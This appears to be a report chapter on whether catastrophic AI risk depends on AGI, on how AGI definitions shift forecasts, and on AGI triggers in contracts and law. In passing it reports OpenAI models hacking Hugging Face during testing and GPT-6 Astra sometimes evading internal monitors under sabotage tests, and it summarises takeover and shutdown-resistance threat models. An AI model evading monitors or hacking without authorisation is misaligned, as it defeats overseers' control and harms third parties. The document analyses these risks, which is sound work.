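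## Whether everyday and catastrophic risks divide along the same line

Many people who separate mundane AI from AGI divide the risks in the same way. They associate mundane AI with ordinary harms, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and false information, and AGI with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh (2024) describes this separation as mainstream in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious".

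There is some basis for associating everyday risks with mundane AI and catastrophic risks with AGI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most discussed route to extinction is an AI that pursues goals harmful to people and resists attempts to switch it off. Writers usually assume that this AI is an AGI or a superintelligence, because a weaker system would fail. But the other main route is accident or misuse, which can involve much narrower systems. For example, researchers found that an AI system built to design medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

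### Astra's cybersecurity rating

GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can find a system dangerous without deciding whether it is AGI. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for this rating, either of which is enough:

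1. The model can find unknown security flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
2. The model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, which none of its earlier models had done. It released Astra two days later, and Axios reported the rating in the same story as Greg Brockman's decision to let users judge whether the model was AGI.

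The rating describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access, and doesn't predict a catastrophe. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and then judged the remaining risk low enough. It had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing in July 2026. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (Hashim) quotes Representative Lori Trahan calling this a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose".

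The chatbots of 2023 were already general on the least demanding definition, but they were nowhere near this threshold. The important change since then was in how well the models perform one kind of task. Astra is also one of the most general systems anyone has built, but this does not show that catastrophic risk arrives with AGI.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

A catastrophe might also develop from ordinary uses of AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that existing systems could increase existential risks from other sources, without any need for AGI. Kasirzadeh develops a related idea by distinguishing two hypotheses:

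- Decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.
- Accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less able to recover, until some triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

Her example of a decisive catastrophe is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources and eliminates people because they might switch it off.

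Her accumulative example is set in 2040 and doesn't involve a superintelligence. AI assistants and connected devices are everywhere, and harms have been building up for years. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, distrust makes it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

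A simple calculation shows how harms that are not catastrophic themselves could add to existential risk. Suppose that the world suffers one serious shock a year, and that it fails to recover from each shock with probability *p*. The chance of a permanent collapse within 20 years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 2%. If weaker institutions raise *p* to 2%, the chance rises to about 33%, even though the shocks are no more frequent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much AI has changed *p*, if at all.

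The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread, but not that they are permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario also relies on an abrupt trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents. Such an attack would be a disaster even in a healthy society, and carrying it out might take the kind of ability that OpenAI rates as critical. The accumulated harms mainly explain why the world doesn't recover.

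### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event and no AI that tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
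3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that is bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, a company can use its wealth to change the law, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

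The second step is the least familiar. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can ignore them more easily. A state that taxed AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens even less. It could pay everyone a generous income, but people would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

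An obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that increases the danger but omit feedback that would reduce it. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and writers' unions have demanded protection from AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and welfare systems to follow different paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

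Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They argue that companies and countries that hold back would lose to those that don't, and that governments could use AI to stop protests before they became effective. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Resistance therefore makes disempowerment less certain, but doesn't rule it out. It would probably work best early on, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers.

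Resistance could also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. Such a conflict could begin before AGI existed, or even if nobody ever built it.

Gradual disempowerment is a fairly weak challenge to the link between AGI and catastrophe, because it requires AI that eventually outcompetes people in almost every role. Such AI is close to the "strong AGI" of the joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors. The argument shows that a catastrophe might not need a sudden jump in ability, but not that it could happen without AGI. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a better example of a catastrophe without AGI, because its harms come from many separate systems.

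### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AGI often confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what its surroundings allow. *AGI is not a milestone* finds both in Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which includes proving unsolved theorems (capability) as well as ordering materials and directing experiments (power). A system can prove a theorem wherever it runs, but it can order materials only if it has access to an account and a budget.

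*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides a loss of control into two steps. A capable system first acquires great power, then uses it against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit AI's power. Companies can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. On this view, no level of ability removes human control by itself, so AGI can't be the point at which people lose it.

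OpenAI made such a choice with Astra, limiting access to the model because of what it could do. But hacking ability also makes the distinction less clear. Greater capability doesn't automatically bring power, but it can make power harder to withhold, because a system that can find unknown security flaws may be able to gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor, but can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

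Competition may also lead people to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many industries have competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation stopped them. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They accept that social media was an exception, where it is hard to trace harm to a particular product. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies may face the strongest pressure to hand decisions to AI.

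Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a company requiring a person to approve every decision would often lose to a less safe competitor. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lighter methods, such as audits and monitoring, will be enough.

People might also lose control through persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought a test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity showed little about whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their forecasts about persuasion among those that have proved false or soon will. Even if the forecasts were correct, they would offer limited reassurance, because a firm that stops checking reliable AI isn't acting against its immediate interests.

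### Attention to present harms

Some critics think the idea of AGI is harmful because it draws attention away from what AI is doing now. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They object to promises of abundance as well as warnings of extinction. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and says it gives governments an excuse not to act on the effects of current systems. Both cite Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who has played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that AGI will help solve climate change.

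Swoboda and colleagues examine the part of this charge that concerns existential risk. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies and politicians towards future dangers. They find no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly asks why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

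Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about current harms. The result counts against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of concern. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament or a funding agency, where time and money are limited. It also doesn't address the complaint about promises, since a health minister who expects AGI to cure most diseases might put off hiring nurses without thinking about extinction.

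Some measures, such as making companies more transparent, help with both kinds of risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that others reduce one kind while increasing the other. Restricting the most powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence while giving those companies even more power over everyone else. Making models widely available would have the opposite effects. In such cases a government has to decide which risk it considers more serious.

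### What remains of a risk-based line

AGI may still matter for particular kinds of catastrophe, but the need for it varies:

| Route to catastrophe | Does it need AGI? | Where to look for warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a dangerous ability | No | Tests of that ability |
| Accumulated harms (Kasirzadeh) | No | How well institutions recover from shocks |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Eventually, or something close to it | How much the economy and the state still depend on people |
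| Takeover by a system with harmful goals | Usually assumed | Tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the access it has |

A regulator who waited for AGI would therefore be too late for some of these dangers. Tests of separate abilities, which some safety rules already use, would help most with misuse but reveal much less about gradual disempowerment, because that depends on how people use the systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI, and how many major company decisions AI makes. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. For superintelligence, she recommends central controls more like those on nuclear weapons.

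## How the definition changes a forecast

People preparing for these dangers can get different estimates of how much time is left, depending on which definition of AGI a forecast uses. Sarma and colleagues call AGI "a family of related concepts", and the dates for two of those concepts can be decades apart. They cite exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

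### One path, several dates

The earlier list of ten skills showed that people who agree on the facts can still date AGI differently. For an example that also includes adoption time, suppose AI can do 50% of cognitive tasks at human level in 2026, 70% in 2028, 90% in 2032 and 99% in 2040, and that firms take ten years to put each new ability to use.

| What a forecaster means by AGI | Date |
|---|---|
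| AI can do half of cognitive tasks | 2026 |
| AI can do 70% of them | 2028 |
| AI can do 90% of them | 2032 |
| AI can do 99% of them | 2040 |
| Firms actually use AI for 90% of them | 2042 |
| AI can do every one of them | After 2040, perhaps never |

Raising the threshold for AGI changes the forecast most when the threshold is already high. Between 2026 and 2028, each extra percentage point takes about five weeks, so raising the threshold from 55% to 65% delays the forecast date by about a year. Between 2032 and 2040, each point takes almost eleven months, so raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than three and a half years.

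Suppose Ana and Ben both accept this path, but Ana predicts AGI in 2028 because her definition requires 70%, while Ben predicts it in 2040 because his requires 99%. They would make the same bets about what AI will be able to do in any given year, so no outcome could prove one of them right and the other wrong.

Clara and Dan, on the other hand, both say 2032, so a survey that asked them only for a date would show them agreeing. Clara accepts the path and requires 90%. Dan requires only 50%, but thinks AI is improving so slowly that it won't reach that level until 2032. In that year, Clara expects people to be needed for a tenth of cognitive tasks, and Dan expects them to be needed for half. If cognitive tasks were the whole economy, the fixed-proportions model would let output grow tenfold under Clara's forecast but only double under Dan's.

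Dates in real forecasts also depend on the share of tasks that AI must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answers were that machines could already do 21.5% of them and would be able to do 60%, or "most tasks", by around 2028. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do 90% by around 2043 and 99% by around 2068.

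### All tasks and all occupations

The strongest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

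Both groups were asked to consider what was feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, for which being human matters in itself. The two ideas are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, and it is hard to see what occupation could be left once machines were better at every task.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
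| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The dates for even odds are 69 years apart. Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain this gap, because the researchers assigned the questions at random and also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a forecast from the 2016 round of 122 years until full automation of labour.

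Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. And only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

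In the invented example, Ana and Ben gave different dates because they required different things. The survey result is more troubling because the requirements were almost identical. It suggests that many respondents had no settled belief about the date and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind.

Another variation supports this. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. For the question about all tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away, although the definition was the same.

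*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data and found the same gap in the raw answers. When asked how likely success was within 20 years, respondents gave a median of 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. Adamczewski combined the two questions, using medians instead of averages, and got a 50% chance by 2073. Combining them avoids choosing whichever result one prefers, but the combined date doesn't answer either question as it was asked. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" gives only the date for tasks.

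The survey's respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three years later. When asked which jobs would be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

Newer figures from the same series are hard to find. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that her team had repeated the survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) appeared on a research website in August 2025, but its survey dates from 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave a median date of 2040 for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

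People also mix up these definitions when they repeat the results. Sarma and colleagues' review devotes a chapter to definitions and describes high-level machine intelligence correctly in its summary, but it later attaches Müller and Bostrom's much easier standard to Grace and colleagues' dates. It also reports that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put the arrival of AGI around 2050, although Cotra was forecasting transformative AI.

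### Metaculus's weaker and stronger questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids some of this trouble by stating exactly what has to happen. It has two main questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and one for a "general" system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the criteria, and Metaculus gave these forecasts in the second half of 2026:

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
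|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a word refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
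| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians are more than three years apart, and the stronger question's robot requirement is probably one reason. Someone who thinks AGI concerns only cognitive work could expect it in 2028 and still give a much later date for the stronger question.

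Systems may have already met most of the weaker criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the view of Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent of the Turing test, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 had done well enough on the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and Metaculus requires a single system to meet every criterion. The rules also require that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Few developers could show this, and it has little to do with how good the system is at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that an old Atari game would not be very difficult, but someone still has to run all four tests on one system.

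The stronger question can be settled without a public demonstration. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, also allows a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Brockman's announcement about Astra doesn't qualify as such a statement because he named no test.

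Fixed criteria let readers see when forecasters change their minds. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about the prospect of conscious machines, the median for the stronger question moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The median for the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has moved in both directions. It was October 2027 in the autumn of 2025, June 2028 on Metaculus the following June, and September 2027 a few months later. Shifts of this size make the forecast a poor basis for planning around a particular month.

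Exact criteria may miss what people care about. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implied a 76% chance that the system that settled the Metaculus question wouldn't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the figure means little, but the worry is reasonable because a system could pass every test on the list and still be unable to learn a new job.

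### Current forecasts and what they refer to

Two founders of DeepMind have made forecasts that sound alike. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. A month earlier, The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed, as one test, checking whether an AI that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

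Most people couldn't do that, so it isn't part of minimal AGI. It is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he still expects that delay and minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between late 2030 and late 2033. Hassabis expects something similar by late 2029. So Legg gives the earlier date for "AGI" but probably expects comparable capabilities later than Hassabis does.

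In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts ability and use separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, and Alexander thinks there is an even chance that it lasts less than ten years. Adding the two medians gives a rough estimate of 2044 for widespread use. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction when they point out that "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be correct.

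Cotra now tries not to use the term AGI. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead: AI systems, together with the chips, power stations and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks it might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She chose this milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would die out too. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy. Her milestone is useful because it exposes this disagreement, which is easy to miss when everyone uses the term AGI.

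| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks typical people can do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests | Median September 2027 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | By late 2028 or late 2029 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four harder tests, including one with a robot | Median November 2030 |
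| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance by 2034 |
| Cotra | AI can survive and multiply without people | More likely than not by early 2036 |

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2036, and they are generally later for forecasters who use a stricter definition. The rows forecast different events, so one person could accept all of them.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) puts 15 forecasts on one chart under a single definition, which it calls "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The chart is therefore more useful for showing how each forecaster's dates have changed than for comparing forecasters with each other. Most forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, several moved later during 2025, and all those revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again.

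Changes are also easier to compare than dates in Grace and colleagues' surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. Counted from the year of each survey, however, the wait fell by 37% for tasks (from 38 years to 24) and by 35% for occupations (from 142 to 93). Researchers seem to have become more optimistic about progress by about the same proportion, whichever question they answered.

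### Questions that are easier to settle

A forecaster can avoid the word AGI by predicting a named task. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry and wiring a new house, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. People can later check whether such predictions came true. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis favours the first group, although somebody still has to decide whether a proof guided by Alpöge counts as AI solving the problem.

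Named tasks can become outdated very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems. Success at a list of tasks may also reveal little about the larger change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted named results for 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about what would follow from those results.

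Economic indicators are closer to what most people care about. In early 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then researchers at Epoch AI, compared their median estimates of how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. They were forecasting the same event with much of the same evidence, so a shared definition doesn't eliminate disagreement, though it does make it easier to investigate. Erdil thought the models were improving slowly at ordinary skills, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change, and that these skills mattered much more to the economy than mathematics did.

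Forecasters can also use indicators to correct their forecasts before the main event. In 2023 Erdil guessed that leading AI companies might each earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after ten years. By early 2025 he thought this would happen in 2028 or 2029, so he moved his growth forecasts earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue was in that range by late 2026.

But an economic date combines a forecast about AI with one about its effects. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would lead to growth of 30% a year. At 75%, such growth becomes as likely as not only when the AI itself has a 67% chance of existing:

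0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

His date for the growth is therefore later than his date for the AI, even if the growth would follow the AI immediately. In practice there would be a delay. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* adds that the most dangerous abilities may appear before the growth does. Someone who watched only the growth figures could miss them.

Conditional forecasts separate what AI will be able to do from how it will affect the economy. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2035, and a 50% chance that growth will exceed 5% by 2040 if it can. Another gives 50% and 80%. If neither expects that growth without such AI, both give it a 40% chance, but the first has more doubt about the economic effect and the second about the technology. Evidence about either would make their growth forecasts diverge. Sarma and colleagues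 recommend conditional questions for governments too, because officials need to know how a forecast would change under a different policy.

Metaculus forecasters expect that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year and 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment figures will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% today. That would be a very large change, but the growth is well below the 20–30% a year that Cotra requires for transformative AI. The forecasters give about a 75% chance that growth will be 11.6% or less, so they think her threshold probably won't have been met five years after AGI.

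Only 35 people had answered the question about growth and 28 the one about jobs, so these figures are much less reliable than the medians for AGI itself. Both questions begin with "after AGI", so the answers still depend on what each forecaster means by the term. Naming a precise condition would fix this, but if the condition were never met, nobody would find out whose forecast was better.

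## Laws, contracts and safety rules that need a dividing line

A judge or regulator may have to decide on a particular day whether AGI has arrived, while forecasters can argue about it for years. A rule therefore needs a trigger, a condition that brings it into force and that someone can check when the rule is supposed to apply. The trigger often differs from what legislators care about. Speed limits, for example, exist to prevent dangerous driving, but police officers measure speed because they have no instrument that measures danger.

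A rule also has to work when people try to get around it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition of such work that experts would apply consistently and that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but it would also restrict safety research. Their narrower definition errs on the side of covering too much.

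People have used or proposed four main kinds of trigger in laws, contracts and safety rules for advanced AI: the word "AGI" itself, a harmful outcome, an amount of computing power, and specific abilities.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that announcement to April 2026. At first the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which includes no test for whether it has been met. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems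 able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor guide to what an AI can do. A company that made $10 billion a year from an ordinary chatbot would meet the criterion after ten years, while a company with a far better system might fail because competitors kept its prices down. The criterion also refers to the *ability* to generate the money, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed about whether it was met long before there was any profit. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear how an AI would itself "generate" a profit. They say that if ordinary sales count, the clause merely gives Microsoft a limited time to benefit, perhaps ten years.

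The two companies also had opposite interests, because the arrival of AGI would free OpenAI of its obligations and end Microsoft's rights. Fletcher and Khan point out that a threshold like this can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology hasn't changed.

In October, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 either way, including models built after AGI.

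The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but its experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies didn't announce one. The companies did agree that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before any declaration, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, which are easier to check than whether a model is AGI.

The clause lasted only six more months. Under the April 2026 terms in Microsoft's *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Both companies can check a date and a sum of money without agreeing on what intelligence is. Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but the payments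 didn't depend on whether he was right. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel.

### "Super Intelligence" as a label

A government can also change what it calls AI without changing any rule. On 29 September 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition.

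In 2020 the US Congress adopted a legal definition of AI that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This includes a program that recommends films. Naming that program "Super Intelligence" doesn't make it better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks or change its maker's legal duties.

The duties that a legal category imposes depend on its definition, not its name. California's law on advanced AI applies to "frontier models". Legislators could rename these "large models" without affecting anybody's duties, but changing the amount of computing power in the definition would add or remove duties for some companies.

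### Banning AGI by its results

Some campaigners want governments to ban AGI, which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025) objects that regulation has to work before the harm occurs, and a rule that refers only to extinction can't take effect until nobody is left to enforce it. Definitions based on economic effects also can't be applied until those effects occur, but people would still be alive to apply them.

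Taken literally, the objection is slightly too strong. A ban on AI that *could* cause extinction applies before anyone dies, just as a ban on dangerous driving applies before a crash. But a breach would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that a system could end humanity when it had harmed nobody. The company's experts would testify that it couldn't, and no safe experiment could settle the question.

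Katalina would ban measurable steps towards the outcome instead. International nuclear controls use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a missile range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload. For AI, the equivalents might be a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though Katalina offers these only as illustrations. A company would be liable for crossing such a line whatever its intentions and even if no harm followed.

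An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asked whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, since courts apply fuzzy definitions all the time, for example when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. Katalina answers that society can survive a court's mistake about a killing. Companies would also have their lawyers look for gaps in a ban on AGI, as multinationals do to avoid tax legally, and a ban that was "80% avoided" would have failed.

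One commenter on Katalina's post doubted that many people propose outcome-based bans, since most proposals limit computing power or chips. Katalina accepted that the claim was probably too broad, but said that campaigners often talk this way. Another commenter thought a slogan needn't be as exact as a statute. The US ban on "assault weapons", for example, had a vague name, but its text listed particular models and features. A third noted that much of that list concerned how military a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Legislators can therefore write a precise rule that has little to do with their purpose.

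A stronger reply is that governments should begin with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as they learn more, because the industry may become harder to regulate while they wait for an accurate one. One commenter would count every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable, for instance because its developers had trained it only on protein structures. Another objected that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. But drug regulators already do something similar by requiring a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. This delays useful drugs, and a broad ban on AI would delay useful systems too.

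Harold, a lawyer in Tokyo, defends vague dividing lines. He cites Japan's tax authority, which keeps its lines ambiguous, publishes guidance that doesn't bind it, and penalises companies that obey the words of the law while defeating its purpose. Katalina worries that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with less rigid rules. Harold replies that any worldwide ban would face this problem, however exact its wording. Enforcing a vague line would also require officials who understood the technology well enough to recognise a bad-faith excuse and could resist pressure from some of the world's richest companies.

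### Counting operations

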